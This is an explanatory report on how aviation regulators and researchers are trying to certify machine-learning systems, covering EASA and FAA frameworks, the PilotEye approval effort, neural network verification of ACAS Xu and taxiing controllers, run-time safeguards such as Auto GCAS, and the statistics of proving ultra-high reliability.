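EASA classifies AI by how the work is divided between the system and the person using it:

| Level | EASA's name | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct interaction with the user and no link to decisions |
| 1 | Augmentation and assistance | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
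| 2 | Human-AI cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it |
| 3 | Advanced automation | Operates with little or no real-time human intervention |

These levels measure something different from design assurance levels. A system that only advises the pilot is at level 1 in EASA's scheme, but its failure condition would still be severe if bad advice could destroy the aircraft.

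The 2024 concept paper covers levels 1 and 2. EASA describes it as a set of usable objectives and says it is not yet definitive guidance. It has legal effect only when EASA brings parts of it into a particular certification project. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) says the agency was already doing this through special conditions, which are requirements for features the normal rules do not cover.

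On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for general rules on AI in aviation. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses.

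A second proposal would adapt this general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists more than a dozen sets of rules to amend, including those for aircraft design, airline operations, drones, air traffic control and crew licensing. Until EASA completes that work, manufacturers still have to negotiate much of their evidence project by project.

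EASA's technical guidance has moved ahead of the rules, which are unfinished even for functions that only advise a pilot. In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue explores level 3 systems, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and facts.

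SAE and EUROCAE are writing the industry standard that would accompany such rules, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It introduces the "machine learning constituent", a bounded package containing one or more models and the data processing they need. Engineers would follow new objectives for data and learning inside the package, and continue to use the existing standards for systems, hardware and conventional software outside it.

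The draft that the committee presented in August 2025 covered only supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answers for training, and only models that stay fixed in service. It also excluded anything above level C, so the draft could not be used on its own for a network whose error could cause a catastrophe, such as one that replaced the radio beams for an automatic landing in fog. A level C network might still contribute to a more critical function, because ARP4754 permits a lower level for one component if an independent, more rigorously built component protects against its errors.

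According to the presentation, a deployed model is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", with allowance for recorded open problems. This traditional view of software doesn't fit a network that misses one glider in a thousand very well. It is also hard to reconcile with the draft's treatment of safety as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. The threshold approach seems more realistic, and it requires someone to decide how many missed gliders are acceptable, and under what conditions.

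The committee has had trouble finishing the standard, ED-324. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In autumn 2026, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The committee had planned examples of the standard's use for the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now expected them in June 2027.

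The FAA has no proposals as detailed as EASA's. In its roadmap, it says that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI, and it sets out principles for developing one. The FAA would begin with less critical uses, learn from experience, and rely on existing aviation rules wherever they are adequate. It treats the data question as an ordinary safety question. For example, the designer of a system that monitors pilots' health would have to show that it works for pilots of every ethnicity.

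The FAA plans to update the roadmap periodically. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which the FAA published, reports on research from September 2021 to September 2024 and still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned systems with confidence.

### PilotEye

PilotEye, a fairly modest product, is an example of how these arrangements work. It uses a camera and a neural network to look for other aircraft and warns the pilot of a small aeroplane about possible collisions. Many gliders and drones do not transmit their position, so conventional traffic displays may not show them. Daedalean supplies the network, and Avidyne, an American avionics company, is applying for certification.

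In December 2021 Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, the approval needed to modify an existing type of aircraft, with EASA reviewing the application at the same time. The companies proposed level C, which Daedalean considered appropriate for a system that only assists the pilot (Avionics News, 2023). This is plausible because PilotEye adds to the pilot's own lookout. If it misses a glider, the pilot is about as likely to see the glider as without PilotEye, unless having the system has led the pilot to look outside less often.

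By April 2022, both authorities had issued documents setting out the special questions the project would have to address. Daedalean's roadmap from that period shows approval in 2023 for traffic detection and a landing aid, followed in 2024 by an upgrade to level B for direct control of an aircraft in an emergency landing. In May 2023, Hughes reported in *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* that Avidyne still aimed for certification of PilotEye that year. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that the date had moved again, to the end of 2024 or early 2025.

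PilotEye was still uncertified in October 2025. *Daedalean PilotEye*, published by the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reported that PilotEye had passed two of four audits and begun the third that summer. In conventional software projects, these audits cover planning, development, verification and the final evidence, in that order, so PilotEye had reached the stage at which regulators would examine its test results in detail. No public record of an approval has appeared since.

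Certification projects often run late, and this one had to test new methods with two authorities, so the delay does not show that regulators found PilotEye unsafe. Bas Gouverneur, Daedalean's chief executive, told AOPA that no practical test of the new concepts had begun before this project. In January, Destinus (2026), a maker of unmanned aircraft, announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. It said civil aviation work would continue, although it also has military customers.

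Daedalean expected PilotEye to be the first safety-critical civil aviation product based on machine learning. Whether it would be depends on what counts as "based on machine learning", because the FAA notes that the latest collision avoidance standards, ACAS X, use weighted risk models developed through machine learning. But ACAS X produces a fixed table of scores for possible manoeuvres, which engineers can inspect and test much more easily than a network that interprets pictures.

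### Extending the process, arguing from properties or examining behaviour

Most work so far has tried to extend existing assurance methods. Engineers keep the hazard assessment, assurance levels and independent checks, and add objectives for data and training. The FAA prefers to place AI within aviation's established system because it credits that system's clear responsibilities and disciplined engineering for the industry's safety record. Manufacturers and regulators also know how to run such a process.

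Conventional objectives are credible partly because of decades of airline service, but learning assurance has no comparable record. Supporters can reasonably answer that this is why the draft standard stops at level C. Companies would introduce learned components where errors do limited harm, then use the experience to decide whether uses at stricter levels are justified.

Daedalean hopes to move beyond level C, and says that reaching level A requires additional verification but the same implementation steps. This is roughly true of conventional software, where the additional verification includes stricter code coverage and more independent checking. Those would add little for a neural network whose weights nobody can interpret. It isn't clear what other verification would justify the higher level, so the experience at level C may not carry over.

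Another approach starts from the general properties that any safe product should have. NASA and the FAA are considering three "Overarching Properties" as an alternative to the usual lists of objectives:

- **Intent:** the developers' definition of the system's behaviour correctly captures what the aircraft and its users need.
- **Correctness:** the system does what that definition specifies under foreseeable operating conditions.
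- **Innocuity:** anything in the system beyond what the definition requires has no unacceptable effect on safety.

A developer has to write an argument for each and support it with evidence. The argument doesn't have to depend on readable code, so this approach suits a learned component better than DO-178C does.

The most ambitious trial is the FAA-sponsored *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, by Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026). They had previously applied the approach to a level D example, where a failure would have only minor consequences. In this trial, they imagined a system that uses three cameras and neural networks to line up an aircraft with the centre of the runway after touchdown, perhaps because the pilots are incapacitated. They considered one version that a person could override and another with no person involved, and assumed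 level A for the research.

Paul and colleagues identified failures in the network, its subsystem and the whole alignment system, then wrote requirements to limit the harm. One requirement applies to the flight management system that receives the networks' output. This approach is sensible for a component whose workings are opaque, because engineers can limit what its mistakes do to the aircraft even if they cannot list them all.

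Innocuity looks like the hardest property to establish. In conventional software, a reviewer can point to a piece of code that no requirement calls for and ask what it does. A network has no separate piece that mistakes cones for helicopters, because the same weights also help it recognise real helicopters. Using three cameras protects against a dirty lens, but if their networks all learned from pictures of dry runways, they may all fail in snow.

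A persuasive argument may also conceal weak evidence. Fixed objectives can be clumsy, but they make it obvious when a developer has skipped a step. With Overarching Properties, much more depends on whether the regulator notices a missing premise. The example Paul and colleagues use is hypothetical, so it cannot show how serious this problem is. When they scored possible examples, they gave the maturity of existing verification evidence a weight of zero and publishability the maximum of nine. That was reasonable for developing a method, but as a result they showed how a level A argument might be organised without showing that a real network could supply the evidence.

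A more radical proposal is to examine a learned system as authorities examine pilots. Pilots study, pass written tests, fly with an examiner and return regularly for simulator checks, but no regulator traces their decisions to individual brain cells. Advocates can argue that if observed behaviour is good enough evidence for pilots, it should be good enough for software. A network could also take a much longer examination, covering millions of situations, and every copy would have the same weights as the one that passed.

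A pilot's examination is short because examiners already know a great deal about people. A candidate who can find the runway at one airport can almost certainly find it at another, and examiners don't test whether candidates can recognise a helicopter. A neural network may pass the same examination and still fail in ways that no human would. In its principle "Avoid Personification", the FAA says that automation may perform a task that people perform, but its modes and malfunctions are notably different, and a pilot who expects it to behave like a person may misunderstand both.

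The FAA also objects that a network, unlike a pilot, cannot be accountable for a decision, so the designer has to answer for how it performs. Identical copies make the examination efficient, but they also make a mistake more serious, because a blind spot in the network is present in every aircraft that carries it, not just in one pilot's flights.

Much of the evidence still has to come from a network's behaviour, because inspecting its internals reveals so little. Learning assurance and Overarching Properties both depend on extensive testing, but they add an account of why the tests cover the right conditions and what happens to the aircraft when the network is wrong. For an advisory function at level C, that combination looks adequate if the data is good and the pilot can easily do without the advice. At level A, developers would have to show that dangerous errors are extremely rare, or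 that something else on the aircraft reliably contains them.

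## Mathematical verification and run-time safeguards

Mathematical verification can cover every input to a network within a stated region, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. An engineer defines the region and the acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier searches the region for an input that gives an unacceptable output. The search ends with a counterexample, a proof that none exists, or no answer because time ran out. The verifier treats the network's weights as numbers, so nobody has to explain what any of them means.

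### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny network steers a taxiing aircraft back to the centreline. Its input *x* is how far the aircraft is to the right of the line, in metres, and its output *y* is how far to turn the nosewheel left, in degrees. Between them are two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)
*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 2)
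*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The requirement is that for every *x* from −3 to 5, *y* stays between 0 and 2 degrees. (Another network steers right when the aircraft is left of the line.)

A quick method is to bound each unit separately. Over this region *h*₁ lies between 0 and 5 and *h*₂ between 0 and 3, so *y* must lie between −3 and 5. That is true but too loose to prove the requirement, because it ignores the fact that both units depend on the same *x*. Splitting the problem by whether each unit is on (positive) or off (zero) gives an exact answer:

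| First unit | Second unit | Values of *x* | Formula for *y* | Range of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −3 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 2 | *x* | 0 to 2 |
| On | On | 2 to 5 | *x* − (*x* − 2) | 2 |
| Off | On | None | – | – |

The last case is impossible, since *x* cannot be both below 0 and above 2. In each of the other three, the formula is a straight line, so checking its ends is enough. Three easy checks therefore prove the requirement for infinitely many positions. If training had multiplied *h*₂ by 0.9 instead of 1, the third formula would be 0.1*x* + 1.8. The network would then command 2.3 degrees at 5 metres, and the verifier would return that position as a counterexample.

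Each extra unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by computing bounds first and splitting only where the bounds are too loose. But *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

### ACAS Xu

*Reluplex* describes a verifier of the same name and its trial on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu looked up its advice in a table that needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which raised concern about fitting it on certified avionics. Researchers trained neural networks to approximate the table and eventually replaced it in a prototype with 45 networks that took up less than 3 megabytes.

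Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Earlier tests of the collision avoidance logic used 1.5 million simulated encounters but could not rule out bad advice between the tested points.

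Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on most of the 45. They proved that 42 networks never give "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They also used Reluplex to prove, for 41 networks, that the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. These proofs took about 110 hours of computing, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four networks.

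Reluplex also found a real fault. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, one network should either repeat that advice or give "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, and its output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

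Another property failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which Reluplex reached an answer. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The researchers later judged the failures acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. They may well be right, but a reviewer should be wary when a requirement is relaxed after the system has failed it, and verification cannot show whether the requirement was right.

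The time a proof takes depends heavily on the range of inputs it covers. For one encounter, proving that the advice stays the same under small changes to the inputs took 6 seconds. When the permitted changes were ten times larger, the proof took four hours.

These proofs cover single pieces of advice and do not show that two aircraft will stay apart over a whole encounter, which also depends on how the advised aircraft turns and what the other one does. Reluplex also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The researchers monitored the rounding errors but did not claim that this guaranteed correct answers.

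Storage is still a problem for ACAS X, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from the German Aerospace Center. The preprint notes that compressing the table into networks alone loses information, and describes a hybrid design called Safety Net that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. The networks can be checked against the table only because ACAS Xu has one, and no such table exists for a camera that looks for runways.

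### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. In 2025 eight teams took part, with 16 sets of problems in the main track, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 results cover 13 verifiers and 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are some of its results:

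| Network's task | Parameters (weights and other stored numbers) | Inputs | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| Classifying images (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Classifying images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
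| Classifying images (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| Classifying images (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

Three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The original attempts at some of these problems took days or never finished.

The overall rate of 94% is less informative, and it isn't a good guide to the chance of verifying any particular aircraft function. "Solved" includes finding a counterexample, and counterexamples made up more than a third of the winner's answers. Nearly a third of all the problems came from one set, about classifying sentences, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Leaving that set out lowers the winner's rate to 91%. Several other sets exclude easy problems, which lowers the overall rate.

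Network size isn't a good guide to how hard verification will be either. The largest network in the table has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner solved every problem for that network. Some of these problems allowed only a single pixel to change, which makes the region to check tiny. Transformers also contain operations that are more complicated than ReLUs and harder to bound tightly.

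A verifier is software and can be wrong. One called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the winner proved 123. The designers of that set had filtered out most problems with counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets. Its result may be correct, but it needs independent confirmation. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a set designed to hide counterexamples from verifiers.

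Vibecheck finished second and received no penalties for wrong answers. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, so a certification authority would struggle to assess its development records in the usual way. It would be better for verifiers to output proofs that a much simpler program can check, and the competition's organisers hope to require this eventually.

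### Why camera-based functions are harder

For ACAS Xu, "an aircraft is close and directly ahead" translates into limits on a distance and an angle. Nobody can write the same statement as limits on the pixel values of a camera image, because it describes an enormous collection of pictures with different aircraft, backgrounds and light.

Researchers usually prove a narrower property called local robustness, which means that slight changes to one particular picture that the network classifies correctly will not change the classification. Such a proof covers only pictures that look almost identical, so a proof about a dry runway gives no assurance about the same runway under snow.

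Even this narrow property often fails. In one set of 45 problems from the 2026 competition, on networks that recognise traffic signs, the winner found counterexamples for 36, and no verifier proved any of the other nine safe.

Another set of problems used networks that recognise indoor objects while the camera moves slightly. The best verifiers solved 99 of 100 problems, but Ladner and colleagues give 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees as examples of the movement. An airliner landing at 70 metres per second travels 0.01 millimetres in about 0.14 microseconds.

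Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. One such network in the competition classified 84% of its test pictures correctly, and verification confirmed that 66% would still be classified correctly after changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. When its developers trained the same design to withstand 8 steps, those figures were 57% and 35%. A runway detector that is wrong on 43% of pictures is of little use, even if it has been carefully verified.

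Another approach is to verify the controller together with a model of what the camera sees. In 2021 Sydney Katz and colleagues applied it to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce the image the camera would see from a given position. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of one for every pixel, so an engineer can specify the range of inputs to verify. The researchers proved that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway for every image the generator could produce.

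A version of this network with 203,000 parameters appeared in the 2026 competition. There were 60 problems, each asking whether the steering command stays within a margin of a simple straight-line formula over part of the region. The command did so in 59 and failed in one, and nine verifiers got all 60 right. (One of the nine, SobolBox, relies on sampling, so its positive answers are not strictly proofs.)

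The difficulty is now showing that the generator covers real conditions, because the proof applies only to images it can produce. If it never produces a wet taxiway reflecting the sun, the controller may still steer onto the grass when it encounters one. Engineers can compare generated images with real ones, but this again raises the question of whether the data represents the operating domain, which learning assurance tries to answer with evidence that falls short of proof.

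### How a run-time safeguard works

Verification leaves gaps wherever the region is incomplete or the verifier runs out of time. A run-time safeguard addresses some of these gaps by limiting what a function can do to the aircraft, whatever caused its mistake. The standards organisation ASTM International describes this design in F3269, published for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended to aircraft in general in 2021.

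For the taxiing aircraft, it might work as follows:

1. The neural network looks at the camera image and issues a steering command.
2. A monitor, which does not use the camera, compares the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the taxiway. It predicts how close the aircraft would come to the edge if the backup took over now.
3. A switching rule disconnects the network if that distance falls below a set margin.
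4. The backup, a simple function that engineers have built to a high assurance level, brakes the aircraft to a stop.
5. The backup keeps control until the aircraft is safe and a further condition is met, such as a pilot's approval. Otherwise control might switch rapidly back and forth.

Engineers then need strong evidence for the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are simple enough to verify with conventional methods. They need much less evidence for the network, and ARP4754 already allows this trade-off.

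Engineers must calculate the margin carefully. Suppose the aircraft is moving at 10 metres per second and heading 5 degrees away from the centreline, so it drifts sideways at 0.87 metres per second. If detection and switching take half a second, it drifts 0.4 metres. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes another 25 metres, during which it drifts a further 2.2 metres. If the satellite position may be wrong by 2 metres, the switch has to act when the wheels appear to be 4.6 metres from the edge. On a taxiway where the wheels normally have only 4 metres to spare, the safeguard would stop the aircraft constantly. Engineers would need a better position sensor, a slower aircraft or a wider taxiway.

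### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a safeguard of this kind that the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014. The complex function here is the pilot, whose brain nobody can verify. The system does not need that verification to protect against a pilot who becomes disoriented, concentrates on a target for too long or loses consciousness in a hard turn.

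Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it recovered immediately, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot passed out and the aircraft entered a steep dive. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

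The designers of Auto GCAS were very concerned about unwanted activations, because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. A system that pulled up during an attack could spoil the mission or endanger the aircraft, and pilots would soon switch it off. The designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. Auto GCAS therefore waits until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it.

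Saves are easier to count than unwanted activations. If the system pulls up half a second before the pilot would have, the flight recording may look much like a save, so investigators have to judge what the pilot would have done next. The number of saves also leaves out dives in which the system acted too late or not at all, so it is not enough to calculate a success rate.

### When a safeguard is not enough

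Auto GCAS works under unusually favourable conditions, because the ground does not move, the map is already on board, and the aircraft's own sensors measure its position and speed. A monitor for a camera system may have much less information. Glare can disable the system and its monitor at once if they share a camera, but if the monitor has an independent sensor that is just as good, the aircraft may not need the camera. Monitoring is most promising where a rough measurement is enough to detect danger, even though normal operation requires a precise one.

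The backup must also put the aircraft in a safe state. Climbing away from a mountain nearly always does, and so does stopping on a taxiway. An aircraft about to land can usually go around if its runway camera fails, but not if it is out of fuel. If the pilot is incapacitated, climbing only postpones the problem, and the aircraft needs a backup as elaborate as an emergency automatic landing system, which requires strong evidence of its own.

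The safeguard may also need to be extremely reliable. Suppose a learned function makes a potentially catastrophic error once in 1,000 hours, and the limit for the aircraft is one catastrophe in a billion hours. The safeguard can then fail on no more than one in a million of those errors, whether because it detects the error too late, the switch is faulty or the backup does not work. It must meet that limit in the conditions that cause the errors, such as fog or heavy rain, which may well affect the monitor too. The saves by Auto GCAS are impressive, but they are far too few to demonstrate anything close to that reliability.

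A safeguard also protects only against the hazards its designers chose. Auto GCAS prevents collisions with terrain, but its map does not show other aircraft, and an automatic climb could bring the fighter closer to one. For PilotEye, the hazard is a glider that the camera fails to detect. A monitor could check that the camera is working and that its output is plausible, but an empty sky is a plausible output. Another sensor or a pilot would have to see the glider to catch the mistake.

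## What failure-free testing and operation can prove

A short calculation gives the amount of failure-free use that would establish extreme reliability for any system, including a safeguard such as Auto GCAS.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is then e^(−λ*n*). A long clean run makes high failure rates hard to believe, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed along the way. Engineers usually rule out any rate that would have given the system less than a 5% chance of getting through. The highest rate that remains satisfies

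e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ*n* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 hours without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 hours on average. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of running that long without failing, not that there is a 95% chance this system meets the limit.

The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which requires *n* to be about three billion hours. One unit running day and night would take about 340,000 years to accumulate them. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 100 years, longer than most of the aircraft would stay in service. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, or 158 years for the same fleet. Even if the A320 family had completed its first 62 million flights without a catastrophic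 software failure, the upper bound on the rate of such failures would still be about one in 20 million flights.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, still highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest level. It also acknowledges that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes.

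### Looking for a shortcut

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered flight software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

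Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs less often than the tests can supply them. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day. But digital flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed saves no time.

Another possible shortcut is to extrapolate. As testers find faults and programmers remove them, a "reliability growth model" uses the rate of improvement to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose chance of failing on any one input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over its first six fixes. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

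Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control program. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

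Redundancy doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together a thousand times as often, once in ten million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and still have a better than 90% chance of never seeing a joint failure. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can therefore disprove independence for fairly unreliable programs but cannot confirm it for extremely reliable ones. In the best-known experiment, 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence would predict.

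### Even odds of another clean run

Passengers and regulators are usually less interested in a bound on the failure rate than in whether the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answered this with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. They considered an observer who starts with no knowledge of the system, which the mathematics represents by giving every failure rate equal weight. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the weight on each rate λ is proportional to e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over all these rates gives

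chance of a further *t* hours without failure = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. It has a 99% chance of lasting ten more hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting a million more.

This result is too pessimistic for most real systems, because engineers are never completely ignorant about something they have built. But it is useful because it shows how much confidence the failure-free test itself contributes. If a regulator wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, and the manufacturer tests it for 1,000, nearly all of the confidence must come from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even a designer who succeeded in building an ultra-reliable system would not know it until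 the system had been used a great deal.

They suggested that engineers could instead avoid depending so heavily on software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed other protection as well. By the 3/*n* bound, about 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support that figure, and a test of that size is feasible.

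### Deaths per mile

The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same calculation to driverless cars, using miles in place of hours. Americans drove nearly three trillion miles in 2013, and crashes killed 32,719 people, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need 12.5 years.

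This is a much easier test than aviation's, since 275 million miles at that speed is 11 million hours instead of three billion. It also sets a low standard, because it shows only that the cars are no more dangerous than the average human driver, including the drunk and the exhausted. Showing that they are better takes far more driving:

| Event | US rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | Event-free miles to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
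|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The figures in the last column are so large because chance affects the number of deaths. In 275 million miles, human driving would lead to three deaths on average, and cars that were 20% safer would lead to 2.4. A single count of deaths is not enough to tell the two rates apart. The safer cars would have only a 9% chance of driving that far without a death, so they would probably fail the simpler test as well.

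In five billion miles, the expected numbers are 54 and 43. The difference of 11 is now just large enough to stand out from random variation of about seven either way. But if a fleet really were 20% safer, a test of this length would have only a 50% chance of proving it. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles. The miles required grow roughly with the square of the precision, so a 5% improvement would take 215 billion, or nearly 10,000 years for the hundred cars.

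The human benchmark is uncertain because police never hear about many minor crashes. It also changes over time. The death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a company might spend years proving that its cars beat an outdated standard. Kalra and Paddock note that fewer miles could be enough if the public only wanted to know that driverless cars were not much worse than human drivers. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and recommended pilot schemes, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Researchers still agree that driving alone cannot prove safety. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate how learned components perform in different situations, treats proof by mileage alone as impractical for rare catastrophes.

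### Counting the evidence from before the test

A developer normally has some reason to expect a system to be safe before testing it on the road. Its engineers may have verified a simple safeguard or run the system in simulation. Bayesian statistics can account for this evidence, but it normally requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people can do this honestly, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the details the assessor makes up.

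Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to avoid that problem. The assessor states only a belief that the evidence can support, then calculates the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with that belief. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed an early version for an expert who is never fully certain of a claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars.

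In their example, the developer aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the developer has succeeded. The assessor says nothing about how bad the cars might be otherwise. The least favourable assumption is that, in the remaining 10% of cases, they are only just more dangerous than human drivers. (Much worse cars would soon have a fatal crash, so a clean record would rule them out more quickly.)

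After 69 million miles without a death:

- The good cars would almost certainly have produced this record, so their weight barely changes, from 0.90 to 0.893.
- The bad cars had a 47% chance of producing it, so their weight falls from 0.10 to 0.047.
- The assessor's confidence is now 0.893 ÷ (0.893 + 0.047), or 95%.

The prior evidence reduces the requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million. But if the assessor had started only 10% confident that the cars met the developer's goal, they would need 476 million miles, more than in the ordinary calculation.

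A similar starting belief would help much less in aviation. If an assessor were 90% confident that a system failed no more than once in 100 billion hours, they would still need about 755 million failure-free hours to be 95% confident that it met the limit of one failure in a billion hours. The fleet of 10,000 aircraft would need 25 years instead of 100.

The conservative method also requires many more miles if people die during testing. Kalra and Paddock's approach needs about five billion miles to support a claim that cars are 20% safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues found that the conservative method would need 79 billion if 43 people died during the test, which is about the number expected if the cars were 20% safer. It needs so many because the assessor's only firm belief was that the cars were probably 100 times safer, and 43 deaths make that belief very hard to maintain.

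The 90% needs evidence of its own, which could come from the developer's history. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten would give 92%, enough for the example. But "success" here means that each earlier product was 100 times safer than a human driver, and establishing that for even one would take more driving than the new test. The projects would also have to be similar to one another, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. Littlewood and Strigini thought that strong claims for particular development methods usually had little evidence behind them.

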